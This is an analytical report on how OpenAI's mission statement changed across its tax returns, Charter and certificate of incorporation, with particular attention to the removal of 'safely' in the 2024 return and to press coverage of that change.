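From 2022, the mission text contained three words about safety, and each applied to something different. "Safely" qualifies "benefits", so it concerns how people gain from AI. "Safe" describes the technology. "Responsibly" qualifies "deploy", so it concerns OpenAI's conduct when it releases a system.

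To find out whether a chatbot that answers medical questions is safe technology, an examiner would look at the chatbot itself, for instance at how often it recommends a dangerous dose. To find out whether OpenAI deployed it responsibly, the examiner would ask whether doctors tested the answers, whether users saw clear warnings, and how quickly OpenAI corrected mistakes. To find out whether it safely benefited people, the examiner would look at the patients. If most of them became healthier but some stopped seeing a doctor and died of treatable illnesses, the chatbot would have brought a benefit that could hardly be called safe.

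Whether a technology is safe and whether it is deployed responsibly are separate questions. OpenAI could test a model carefully and still miss a serious flaw, in which case it would have deployed unsafe technology responsibly. It could also rush out an untested model that turned out to be harmless, which would be irresponsible even though the technology was safe.

Misuse is a harder case. A coding model might work as intended and save programmers time, but also help criminals write malicious software. Some engineers would call the model safe because it does not malfunction, while others would say that a safe model has to refuse such requests. Adding "safely" was probably most useful here, because "safely benefits humanity" makes that dispute less important by counting the harm against the benefit whether or not the model has a defect.

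Adding "safely" also put safety in the opening sentence. An AI that greatly benefited people but put them at serious risk could have satisfied the sentence labeled as the mission in the 2021 text, though not the goal that followed. It would have satisfied neither in the 2022 text. The position matters because people often quote only the first sentence of a mission statement.

But "safely" applied to the general-purpose AI that OpenAI was trying to build, and OpenAI described ChatGPT as a step towards it, so the word may have set a condition for that future system more than for existing products. The goal in the second sentence covered "AI technology" of any kind, including products already in use. Someone who thought that OpenAI had released ChatGPT carelessly in 2022 would therefore have found better support in "responsibly deploy", which OpenAI had added a year earlier to much less notice.

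None of the three words directly covers how OpenAI develops its systems. In "develop and responsibly deploy", "responsibly" modifies only "deploy", and OpenAI did not promise to build AI safely. The text does not clearly rule out training a dangerous model behind weak security, or cutting short safety research to finish before a competitor, so long as what the laboratory eventually releases is safe. It is fair to read "safe AI technology" as excluding a dangerous model even before its release, but that reading concerns the model itself, not the haste or secrecy with which the laboratory made it.

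OpenAI did not tie any of these words to a standard that an outsider could measure. It did not specify an acceptable level of risk, a test that a model had to pass or who would judge the result. Nor did it say whether a model had to be safer than its predecessor, safer than a human expert or just safe enough for its benefits to outweigh its harms. A measurable commitment might be not to release a model if outside testers find that it gives substantial help in making a biological weapon. People could still argue about what counts as "substantial", but they would know which evidence to look for.

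The phrase "responsibly deploy" stayed the same from 2021 to 2023, while OpenAI's account of its precautions changed. For 2021, OpenAI emphasized control over access, including the review of each app before launch. For 2022, it described iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, monitors how people use it and adds protections as problems appear. For 2023, it emphasized testing, such as attempts by outside experts to find dangerous behavior. The wording left OpenAI to decide each year what responsibility required, though the changes are no sign of bad faith, since methods should change as products do.

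### The 2023 return: the same mission and a different program description

Altman signed the OpenAI return for 2023 on November 13, 2024, two days before the extended deadline. The mission lines kept the previous year's wording, including "safely", although most of the board had changed. Of the six directors who remained in the autumn of 2023, only Altman and D'Angelo were still serving in November 2024, judging by ProPublica's list of directors. The audit committee now approved the return instead of the full board.

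The first return that the new board handled after the crisis still included "safely". This does not show that the new directors particularly wanted to keep the word, because a preparer could have copied the text from the previous year, as OpenAI seems to have done for much of the period before 2021.

The program description had to be new, and it contains most of the return's information about safety in practice. OpenAI reported publishing its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. It listed work on system cards, which are documents about a model's risks and safeguards, and on red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model behave dangerously. It also mentioned CBRN evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

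One would expect this work from a laboratory that wanted to "responsibly deploy safe AI technology", but OpenAI listed its activities without giving results. It did not report how many experts took part, which dangers they found or whether any finding delayed a release. It reported more than $15 million in grants and API credits for nonprofits, other social benefit organizations and research sponsorships, but gave no comparable figure for safety.

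The Preparedness Framework came nearest to a standard. In the version published in December 2023, OpenAI graded models by their risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and said that it would not deploy those that still scored above a set level after safeguards. That is far more specific than anything on the mission lines, but OpenAI wrote the framework itself and could revise it. The framework also came about nine months after the release of GPT-4, the most important product in the same program description, so OpenAI had to rely on earlier tests, including red teaming, when it decided to release that model.

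OpenAI called GPT-4 a model "widely considered a step change improvement" in what language models could do. It then wrote that the public could use "advanced language models" free of charge through ChatGPT, but did not say that these included GPT-4. In 2023, ChatGPT users generally had to pay for GPT-4, and people who could not afford a subscription used a weaker model. Free access therefore helped OpenAI distribute benefits widely, but it did less to meet the promise that they would be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

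The framework, the red teaming and GPT-4 came from the for-profit companies, and the charity's own contribution to safety was much smaller. Of the $2.6 million it gave in grants, $333,333 went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, for "Research to ensure AI Safety". Duke University received the same amount for research on AI and morality. Several smaller grants paid for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow.

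OpenAI connected those companies to the charity by stating in its return for 2023 that each of its related organizations "is legally bound to pursue" the nonprofit's mission. For 2022, OpenAI had added that this meant following its principles of safety and broad benefit "unencumbered by profit incentives". It removed that explanation for 2023, although the mission lines did not change between those two years, and used the shorter sentence again for 2024.

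OpenAI may have made the cut for length, since the whole program description was shorter. The cut did not release the companies from any duty, because their duties came from their own governing documents, not from a description on a tax return. In Schedule O, OpenAI repeated its assurance that these documents put exempt purposes ahead of profits, but it did not quote them. It also did not say whether the companies were bound by the mission on the tax return, which included "safely", or the one in the Charter, which it had told investors in 2019 came first.

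The nonprofit's board was first responsible for enforcing the legal duty. In November 2023 it removed Altman as chief executive of the whole enterprise, which showed the extent of its power, but his return showed how difficult that power was to use. Schedule O records that Altman lost the post on November 19, that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, held it for ten days, and that Altman regained it on November 29. On the day Altman returned, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined.

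The episode led Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, to ask California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit still followed its purpose or had come under the "effective control" of the for-profit company it was supposed to govern. The removal itself suggests that the nonprofit did have control, since a charity with no real control could not have dismissed Altman. But three of the four directors who voted to remove him lost their seats within days, and their replacements would have known this when they considered how hard to press the company about safety.

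The nonprofit ended 2023 with three voting directors and reported only two employees for the year, but it listed at least six related companies on its return and said they were bound to its mission.

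## The filing for 2024: one sentence, without "safely"

On both mission lines of its return for 2024, OpenAI wrote: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." The full statement is 13 words long and replaced the 63-word version on its returns for 2022 and 2023. OpenAI cut everything about safety, money and the even distribution of benefits, and reworded most of what was left.

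| Part of the mission | 2022 and 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The work | "build" | "ensure" |
| The technology | "general-purpose artificial intelligence" | "artificial general intelligence" |
| Who should benefit | "humanity" | "all of humanity" |
| How people benefit | "safely" | absent |
| Money | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | absent |
| Belief about AI | "profound, positive impact on the world" | absent |
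| Safety of the technology | "safe AI technology" | absent |
| Release | "responsibly deploy" | absent |
| Distribution of benefits | "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | absent |

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI cut more than the word "safely" from its 2024 filing. It also removed the phrase "safe AI technology", the clause on financial return and the aim of spreading benefits widely and evenly, which had been on all eight earlier returns, through four rounds of edits. "Safely" was the newest term removed and had been on only two returns.

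OpenAI could reasonably argue that the new sentence still implies safety, because an AGI that killed or impoverished millions of people would not benefit all of humanity. But the argument is weak for risks that don't end in harm. Suppose OpenAI released a system that it thought had a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe, and nothing went wrong. If everyone benefited, OpenAI would have met the new mission. Under the old one, a critic could have objected that the benefit had not come safely and that OpenAI had not released the system responsibly.

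For anyone judging OpenAI's behavior, "responsibly deploy" may be the bigger loss. It was the only phrase on the mission lines about how OpenAI should put its systems into use. Without it, an examiner can judge only outcomes, and those of releasing a powerful model can take years to become clear.

The clause on financial return described the charity accurately through the end of 2024. That year the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and $686,838 in investment income, spent $7.8 million and covered the difference from savings. It was not trying to earn a profit. By the time Altman signed the return, nearly all of the charity's wealth depended on what investors thought the company was worth. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), the announcement of the restructuring, board chair Bret Taylor wrote that the nonprofit held equity in the company worth about $130 billion and would receive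 more if the company reached a valuation milestone.

It had become debatable whether such a charity was unconstrained, though it could carry on even if its shares lost most of their value. Accuracy was a good reason to cut the clause, but a drafter could also have cut it because it was inconvenient. Cutting it gave OpenAI no new legal freedom, because the tax rules against passing a charity's earnings to insiders apply however the charity describes its mission in its filings.

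OpenAI kept part of the pledge on distribution, since "all of humanity" means much the same as "widely", but it dropped "evenly". If AGI gave every person on Earth free medical advice and made a few thousand shareholders enormously rich, it would benefit all of humanity, but its benefits would not be as evenly distributed as possible.

The statement that AI could have a "profound, positive impact" went too. It was an opinion and had committed OpenAI to nothing.

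### What OpenAI reworded

OpenAI broadened its mission by changing "build" to "ensure". It can now pursue the mission without building anything, for instance by funding research or lobbying governments to regulate AI. The mission also covers AGI that other companies build, so OpenAI would fail in it if a rival's AGI came first and did great harm, even if OpenAI's own products were faultless. In this respect the new text is closer to those of 2016 to 2020, when OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", than to those of 2021 to 2023.

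The verb "ensure" also suits the charity that filed the form, which had one employee in 2024 and was never going to build AI itself. But no single organization can ensure that a technology benefits everyone, so it is hard to fault OpenAI for missing that goal. The earlier commitment to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" was at least about something OpenAI controlled.

The switch from general-purpose AI to AGI made the mission narrower, though it has received much less attention than the loss of "safely". ChatGPT could arguably be called general-purpose AI, but the Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a much higher bar. The 2024 return does not define AGI or use the term in its program description. By its own account, OpenAI had not built AGI when it filed. Taylor wrote in October 2025 that the nonprofit now had a path to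 major resources "before AGI arrives".

Read literally, the 2024 mission did not cover anything that OpenAI was selling. The old text did, because its second sentence concerned "AI technology" of any kind. A parent who believed that ChatGPT had harmed their child could have quoted the 2023 return and asked whether ChatGPT was safe AI technology, responsibly deployed. OpenAI would presumably say that its products are steps towards AGI and that the 2024 mission applies to every step. That is a fair reading, but the text does not state it.

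The change to "all of humanity" is the only one that clearly makes the mission more demanding. "Humanity" alone is easier to read as a total, in which some people's gains outweigh other people's losses. On the strictest reading of the new phrase, every person must end up better off. Hardly any technology could meet that standard, since a translator who loses their job to AI, for example, may never recover the income. A more practical reading is that no country or class of people should miss out. Even then, the sentence sets no minimum, so OpenAI could satisfy it with a very small benefit for most people.

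### When OpenAI changed the text

Altman signed the previous return, which had the old mission, in November 2024 and the return with the new mission on November 17, 2025, so OpenAI changed the text between those dates. The later return uses the nonprofit's new name, adopted 20 days earlier, so it was completed after the restructuring.

Other parts of the return show signs of late and hasty editing. In its return for 2023, OpenAI mentioned a past program called "OpenAI Scholars" and described the nonprofit as "the governing body for all of OpenAI". For 2024, these became "OpenAI Foundation Scholars" and "the governing body for all of OpenAI Foundation". Read literally, the second phrase means that the foundation governs itself. Someone seems to have inserted the new name into the previous year's text without checking the result.

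A return prepared in this way is poor evidence that the board weighed each word deleted from the mission statement. The new sentence was almost the same as one OpenAI had used in its Charter since 2018, and Taylor gave the mission in those terms when he announced the restructuring. Most likely, someone replaced wording that OpenAI used mainly on its tax returns with the sentence it used everywhere else.

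This would explain where the words came from, but not why OpenAI adopted them when it did. OpenAI used different wording on the mission lines of its filings for years after it published the Charter, and it made the two match only once it had restructured. The restructuring may have prompted the change simply because lawyers were writing the mission into new corporate documents that autumn. It may also have made some of the old promises unwelcome. OpenAI gave no reason on the form.

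### The rest of the return

The mission lines no longer mention safety, but the program description mentions it much more often. OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" three times in the description for 2023, and "safe", "safely" or "safety" eleven times in the one for 2024. It also revised its account of the charities it had supported over the years. In the 2023 version they were focused on "technology, economic impact and justice", and in the 2024 version on "AI research, safety, and economic impact".

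The program description also still contains the key phrase of the mission OpenAI had just replaced, apart from a missing abbreviation. OpenAI wrote that it had formed the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who oversee the safety of its models, because it recognized the importance of "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity". It ended the description, as it did for 2023, by looking forward to "safe, effective, and productive" general-purpose AI. On the return for 2020, OpenAI had put an older mission on the mission lines and the AGI mission in the program description, whereas for 2024 it put the AGI mission on the mission lines and the older wording in the description.

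Most of the other achievements on the list have some connection to safety. OpenAI reported that it gave experts on misinformation, hateful content and bias early access to Sora, its text-to-video model, to test it. It announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory of how scientists can use AI safely in biology laboratories. It introduced deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of safety rules so it can reason about them. It published two papers on red teaming, one about its work with outside testers and the other about automating the process. The main exception is o1-mini, a cheaper reasoning model that OpenAI offered for free and praised for its speed and coding skill.

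The retained phrase is good evidence that OpenAI did not set out to remove the idea of safety from the return, since a drafter with that aim would hardly have left the old mission in the middle of page 2. It is weaker evidence that safety is still part of the mission, because the program description covers what OpenAI did in a particular year, and OpenAI can write an entirely different one the next year. OpenAI also repeated in the description that its related organizations are "legally bound to pursue" the nonprofit's mission, but a reader who looks up that mission on the page will find the sentence without "safely".

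#### Grants

The charity gave away $7.6 million in 2024, nearly three times as much as in 2023. It labeled 14 of its 22 grants "Superalignment Research Grant". Superalignment is OpenAI's term for the problem of getting AI systems that are much more capable than people to do what people intend.

| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research | 14 | $4,927,000 | 65% |
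| AI Safety Fund, through Meridian Prime | 1 | $1,000,000 | 13% |
| Center for AI Safety | 1 | $333,333 | 4% |
| Economic opportunity, education, farming and other purposes | 6 | $1,350,000 | 18% |
| Total | 22 | $7,610,333 | 100% |

The 14 superalignment grants went to 13 recipients, because the University of Michigan received two. Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley got the most, at $950,000 each. Except for EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that got $250,000, all the recipients were universities or research institutes. The 13 recipients, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for AI Safety together received 82 percent of the charity's grants.

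In 2024 the charity itself spent most of its money on safety, unlike in earlier years, when its grants went to causes such as Black Girls Code. But it made the 2024 grants at least ten months before Altman signed the return with the new mission. "Safely" was still on its mission lines then, so the grants aren't evidence of how the charity would behave after the change. The return also doesn't include the company's accounts, so we can't tell from it how much the company spent on safety.

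#### Profit and governing documents

In its return for 2024, OpenAI removed its claim to be free of the need for financial return, but in Schedule O of the same return it repeated its assurance that the subsidiaries' governing documents must "give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants". The deletion is therefore difficult to read as an announcement that profit now came first.

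The assurance, however, describes the capped-profit subsidiaries of 2024, a structure OpenAI had replaced before Altman signed. "Exempt purposes" are whatever charitable purposes the law recognizes, which need not include safety. OpenAI was also inconsistent about whether it had followed a written policy or procedure for evaluating joint ventures. It answered "Yes" on Part VI line 16b, but explained in Schedule O that it does not have a written joint venture policy for its for-profit subsidiaries.

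OpenAI reported only a name change under Part VI line 4, which suggests that the nonprofit's legal purpose stayed the same. The answer does not show what that purpose is or whether it mentions safety. OpenAI also told the IRS that it makes no documents available to the public "except as required by law", so a reader has to get the certificate of incorporation from a state government.

The board that oversaw the return had grown from three voting directors to nine, eight of whom OpenAI counted as independent. The charity paid these eight nothing, but its related organizations paid each between $53,494 and $143,702, or about $971,000 in all. The IRS allows a director to count as independent while receiving reasonable pay for board service, but these directors were paid by the company's side of the enterprise, and they are supposed to hold the company to the charity's mission.

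### How the change became known

The return became public in November 2025 but attracted little notice for about three months. On February 13, 2026, Willison published his comparison of the mission text on all nine returns. He had extracted the statements and used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to arrange them as successive versions of one file, so that anyone could see what was deleted and added each year. He noted that "there's no mention of safety any more" and joked that OpenAI could now concentrate on financial returns, but he did not argue that OpenAI had become less safe.

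Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wrote about the deletion of "safely" that month in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. His school republished the article under the title *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*.

Ebrahim first notes that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary by 2024, in return for a capped share of future profits but no seat on the nonprofit's board. Late that year, other investors put in $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional business with no cap on profits. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and in November it filed a mission statement that no longer included "safely" or the clause on financial return. In December, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a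 $41 billion investment. Ebrahim also cites a report by the technology newsletter Platformer that OpenAI has disbanded its "mission alignment" team. He concludes that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI is putting profits ahead of the safety of its products. He thinks this matters even more because OpenAI faces lawsuits that accuse it of negligence, psychological manipulation, wrongful death and assisted suicide.

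The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the company's stock and Microsoft 27 percent, which Ebrahim takes to mean that the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. He acknowledges that the October 2025 agreement with California includes protections. A safety committee may be able to halt a product's release, the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and the nonprofit appoints all of those directors. But neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so he expects it will be hard to hold either board responsible for safety. All but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they largely oversee themselves.

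Ebrahim prefers two other models. When the California health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required that a separate foundation receive 80 percent of its equity. The Philadelphia Inquirer has been a public benefit corporation since 2016 but belongs to a nonprofit, the Lenfest Institute, and he thinks this structure has let it attract investment while protecting its journalism. He faults OpenAI's board, which he says has "apparently abandoned its mission of safety", and the attorneys general who let it happen.

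His point about accountability is the strongest part of the argument. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calls the duty to consider only the mission the most important concession the attorneys general won. If directors must decide safety questions by the mission alone, it matters a great deal whether the mission mentions safety. Under the one-sentence version, they must decide for themselves how much risk is compatible with benefiting all of humanity. But the text that binds them is in the corporate documents and agreements, so they would be in the same position if OpenAI had not changed the wording in its tax return.

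His claim about profit is weaker. A deletion cannot be an explicit signal, and OpenAI states in the same return that exempt purposes come before profit. The investor pressure he describes is real, and it supports his worry about OpenAI's incentives better than the change of wording does.

He also treats ownership and control as the same thing. A shareholder with 26 percent of ordinary stock would usually have about 26 percent of the votes, but, as Ebrahim notes, the foundation holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. Taylor wrote in the October announcement that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". It is fair to ask whether the foundation's directors will use that control against the company's commercial interests, because the two boards overlap.

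Ebrahim writes that there is no indication whether Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, knew that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission statement. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI is dated October 27, 2025, three weeks before Altman signed the return, so Bonta could not have seen the filed version when he made it. He could see the one-sentence mission, though, because the restructuring agreements rely on it.

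### Corrections to Fortune's account, and OpenAI's explanation

On February 23, Fortune published an article by Catherina Gioino titled *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. It brought Ebrahim's argument to a much larger audience and printed the mission statement's wording for every year. The article conflicts with the returns on several points, and other writers may repeat its errors.

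- According to Fortune, "safely" was in every previous IRS filing. OpenAI used the word only on the returns for 2022 and 2023, as Fortune's own list of wordings shows. "Safe AI technology" is the phrase that was in all the earlier filings.
- OpenAI changed the statement five times, on the returns for 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024. There were six wordings, but the first of them was not a change.
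- Fortune described the return for 2024 as the last on which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status. The nonprofit is still exempt. Aprill explains why it remains a public charity, and it has since filed a return for 2025.
- Fortune reported that the nonprofit had ceded 74 percent of its control, which repeats Ebrahim's confusion of stock with control in a stronger form.
- Fortune credited Ebrahim with being the first to notice the change. He did not claim this, and wrote that "highly specialized outlets" had already covered it.

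Fortune's list of wordings is also a poor source to quote from, because it marks up each year's edits, and in a plain-text copy the deleted words run into the new ones. For example, the entry for 2018 and 2019 ends with the sentence about sharing plans openly, which OpenAI had removed.

Ebrahim's article includes no comment from OpenAI. Fortune's quotes OpenAI as saying that "we rephrased our mission" and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". Gioino presents this as the explanation OpenAI gave for the changes when it announced the restructuring. If so, OpenAI made the statement months before anyone reported that "safely" was missing, and was not responding to Ebrahim.

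The statement may not concern the tax return. In it, OpenAI also quotes its March 2019 plan to pursue the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI and sharing the benefits. OpenAI seems to have been explaining how its public mission had developed since its founding, years before it put the same words on a return. As a defense of the 2024 text, the explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI may well have had the same goal throughout, but in 2019 it still said it would pursue that goal by building "safe AGI", which it left out of the mission lines in 2025.

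Both articles quote one other passage in OpenAI's favor. On its website, OpenAI says that its mission requires advancing "AI's capability, safety, and positive impact" at the same time. So OpenAI still publicly connects safety with the mission, but in an explanation that it can revise more easily than the mission itself.

### The return for 2025

The New York Times obtained the nonprofit's next return and reported on it on December 1, 2026, in an article that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes at length. The charity began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion in equity in the for-profit company and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. This made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

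The Times called the filing for 2025 OpenAI's first tax filing since it completed the restructuring. It is the first to cover a period after the restructuring, but Altman also signed the 2024 return after the restructuring was complete.

The nonprofit also reported about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations in 2025, over five times the total for 2024. The purposes seem to have changed too. In December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), the foundation announced $40.5 million to 208 local nonprofits for work such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and teaching people about AI. If those are the grants on the return, that would leave roughly half a million dollars for everything else, including the safety research that had received $6.3 million the year before. The remainder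 could be higher, because the figures are rounded and a charity may announce a grant in one year and record it in another.

If safety grants fell in 2025, the drop might not last. The OpenAI Foundation has since made "AI Resilience" one of its three initial programs, to support technical work that increases AI's benefits and reduces its risks. The foundation had far more to spend by then, so even a small share of its budget could exceed everything it gave to safety research in 2024.

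The reported details of the 2025 return are all financial and do not include the mission statement. OpenAI probably used the one-sentence mission again. The same sentence, without "safely", appears in Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026) and at the top of the foundation's website. Until the wording of the 2025 return is public, though, it is safest to say only that OpenAI made the change on its 2024 return.

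## The one-sentence mission in OpenAI's Charter and certificate of incorporation

The sentence on the 2024 return, which Gioino (2026) presented as OpenAI's new mission, was new only to the mission lines of the returns. By the time Altman signed that return, OpenAI had used almost the same words in its Charter for more than seven years, and it made them the nonprofit's legal purpose in 2020.

### The Charter of April 2018

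In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It defined AGI in the middle of the sentence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Without that definition, the sentence is the same as the mission on the 2024 return. On April 18, 2018, Clark (2018), OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified to Congress in similar words that the company's goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity", both by technical work and by analyzing AI's effects.

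The mission sentence stands alone on the 2024 return. In the Charter, OpenAI followed it immediately with a sentence saying that it would "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and would also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". That outcome is safe and beneficial AGI, so readers of the Charter learn that unsafe AGI would not count as success, which readers of the 2024 return have to infer.

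OpenAI then committed itself to four principles. Under one of them, "Long-term safety", it promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to persuade other laboratories to adopt that research. It also worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not name anyone to judge whether a rival's values were good enough. It never put a comparable pledge on the mission lines of its tax returns.

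Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. This partly overlaps with the clause on distribution in the returns up to 2023, but in the Charter OpenAI did not promise to spread the benefits evenly or claim to be free of any need for financial return. It expected "to marshal substantial resources" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. Eleven months after the Charter, it announced the capped-profit subsidiary.

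The other two principles concern technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The leadership principle gave OpenAI a reason to keep building stronger models, which is in some tension with the worry about a race.

These safety commitments do not fully replace what OpenAI later cut from its return, because nearly all of them concern AGI rather than existing products such as chatbots. The Charter has the stronger text on races between laboratories.

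OpenAI's definition of AGI has also varied. In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* kept the mission's familiar wording but described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could be smarter than people at every kind of desk work and still be unable to nurse a patient or repair a roof. It might then meet the 2023 definition but not the Charter's, depending on how much of the economy consists of physical work.

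### The Charter in 2026

OpenAI still publishes the Charter, and in October 2025 it promised California that it would keep doing so. According to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the for-profit company to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it carries out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the key concessions the state obtained.

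Descriptions of the Charter's legal force differ. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes interviews about AI, said in its introduction to an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer that the Charter "remains binding". But Not for Private Gain, a statement Whitmer co-signed, explained that the pledge to stop and assist would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not. The two accounts can be reconciled because OpenAI has promised the two states that it will use the Charter, and they could object if it stopped, but the certificate does not oblige OpenAI's directors to stop competing with a safer rival.

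In April 2026 OpenAI published a second set of principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated the mission sentence and listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not mention the Charter or explain whether the new list replaced it, although he promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". By June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by these five principles in its public policy agenda.

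None of the five is titled safety, but Altman discussed it under several of them. He wrote that OpenAI has a responsibility to build and deploy AI "in a way that minimizes harm" and should err on the side of caution when uncertain. He also wrote that it needs to make safe systems and continue its technical work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The promise to minimize harm covers building AI as well as deploying it, so it is broader than "responsibly deploy", the phrase OpenAI had cut from its return five months earlier. The pledge to stop competing and assist has no real equivalent on the new list. Altman expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not promise to stop competing with anyone.

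The Charter therefore remains a document that OpenAI has told two states it will follow. Eight years after the Charter, OpenAI wrote another account of how it thinks about its work, and it now cites the newer one more readily.

### The purpose in the certificate of incorporation

OpenAI filed its first certificate of incorporation with Delaware on December 8, 2015. In it, OpenAI gave its specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to" artificial intelligence. OpenAI also stated that the technology would benefit the public, that the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and that it was not organized for anyone's private gain. The certificate did not mention safety or AGI.

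This purpose was very broad. For example, a charity that paid university students to write better spam filters would have satisfied it. The most distinctive element was open-sourcing, or publishing software so that anyone can use and change it. The words "when applicable" left OpenAI to decide when to do this.

The founders had talked a good deal about safety. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarizes emails that became public in 2026 as trial exhibits. In June 2015 Altman proposed a laboratory whose mission would be to "create the first general AI", and wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In October he suggested a Safety Board to act as a "second key" before the release of anything dangerous. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. But the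 bylaws that OpenAI sent to California's charity registry in 2017 have no heading about safety or the release of technology. The founders also left safety out of the nonprofit's stated legal purpose.

OpenAI amended the certificate on April 23, 2020. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general, quotes the amended purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Field quotes what appears to be the same clause at greater length. In that version, OpenAI will pursue the purpose partly by "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research", and "may also" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology and its associated benefits", including studies of AI's effects on society and research on safety policy.

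The word "safely" appears in the nonprofit's legal purpose, but only in a sentence about what the nonprofit is allowed to do. The wording is "may also", so the nonprofit could spend nothing on safety research and still comply. An attorney general who wanted to enforce safety would have to rely on the main clause and argue that dangerous AGI does not benefit all of humanity. The permission does extend to developing AI safely, which the mission lines never clearly did.

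The amendment also removed the commitment on open source. OpenAI now promised only to seek to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit when applicable. That year it began giving developers access to GPT-3 without a copy of the model, which distributed the technology without open-sourcing it. OpenAI had dropped its pledge of open sharing from its tax return five months before it amended the certificate.

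Field describes the exhibit containing the longer clause as the articles that OpenAI filed on December 8, 2015. But the certificate with that date in California's registry has the older purpose, about funding, and OpenAI was still giving the state that certificate as its founding document in August 2017. Field's text is most likely the 2020 version. A restated certificate in Delaware must include the original filing date, which could explain the mistake. Anyone who relied on the 2015 date would conclude that the AGI sentence had been OpenAI's legal purpose from the start.

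OpenAI's "No" on the 2020 return, in answer to the question about changes to its governing documents, may have been correct despite the amendment. If OpenAI kept to its usual timetable, it filed its 2019 return late in 2020, months after the amendment, and had no changes since that filing to report. Even so, the answer doesn't reliably show whether the nonprofit's purpose changed in 2020.

The nonprofit changed its name in October 2025, which required amending its certificate again, but its purpose seems to have stayed the same. In their memorandum that month, the California Department of Justice (2025) and OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep the mission in its certificate and that the for-profit company would have an identical one. The company's certificate, filed on October 28, adopts the mission as its public benefit and addresses safety separately, in a provision on how the directors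 must make safety decisions.

### Where the returns disagreed with the other texts

OpenAI sometimes worded the mission differently. When it announced the subsidiary in March 2019, it described the mission as "ensuring the creation and adoption of safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), written for a company through which people invested in OpenAI, gave the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI "is developed and benefits all of humanity". In it, OpenAI warned investors that this mission and the Charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the mission was "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial".

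| Date | Text outside the returns | Role of safety in that text | Mission lines of a return for the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | First certificate: fund AI research, development and distribution | None | 2016: advance digital intelligence, help build "safe AI technology" |
| April 2018 | Charter: ensure AGI benefits all of humanity | Separate commitments | 2018: as for 2016, without the pledge to share openly |
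| March 2019 | Announcement of the subsidiary: "safe and beneficial AGI" | Part of the mission | 2019: same as 2018 |
| April 2020 | Amended certificate: ensure AGI benefits all of humanity | Work the nonprofit "may also" support | 2020: almost the same as 2019 |
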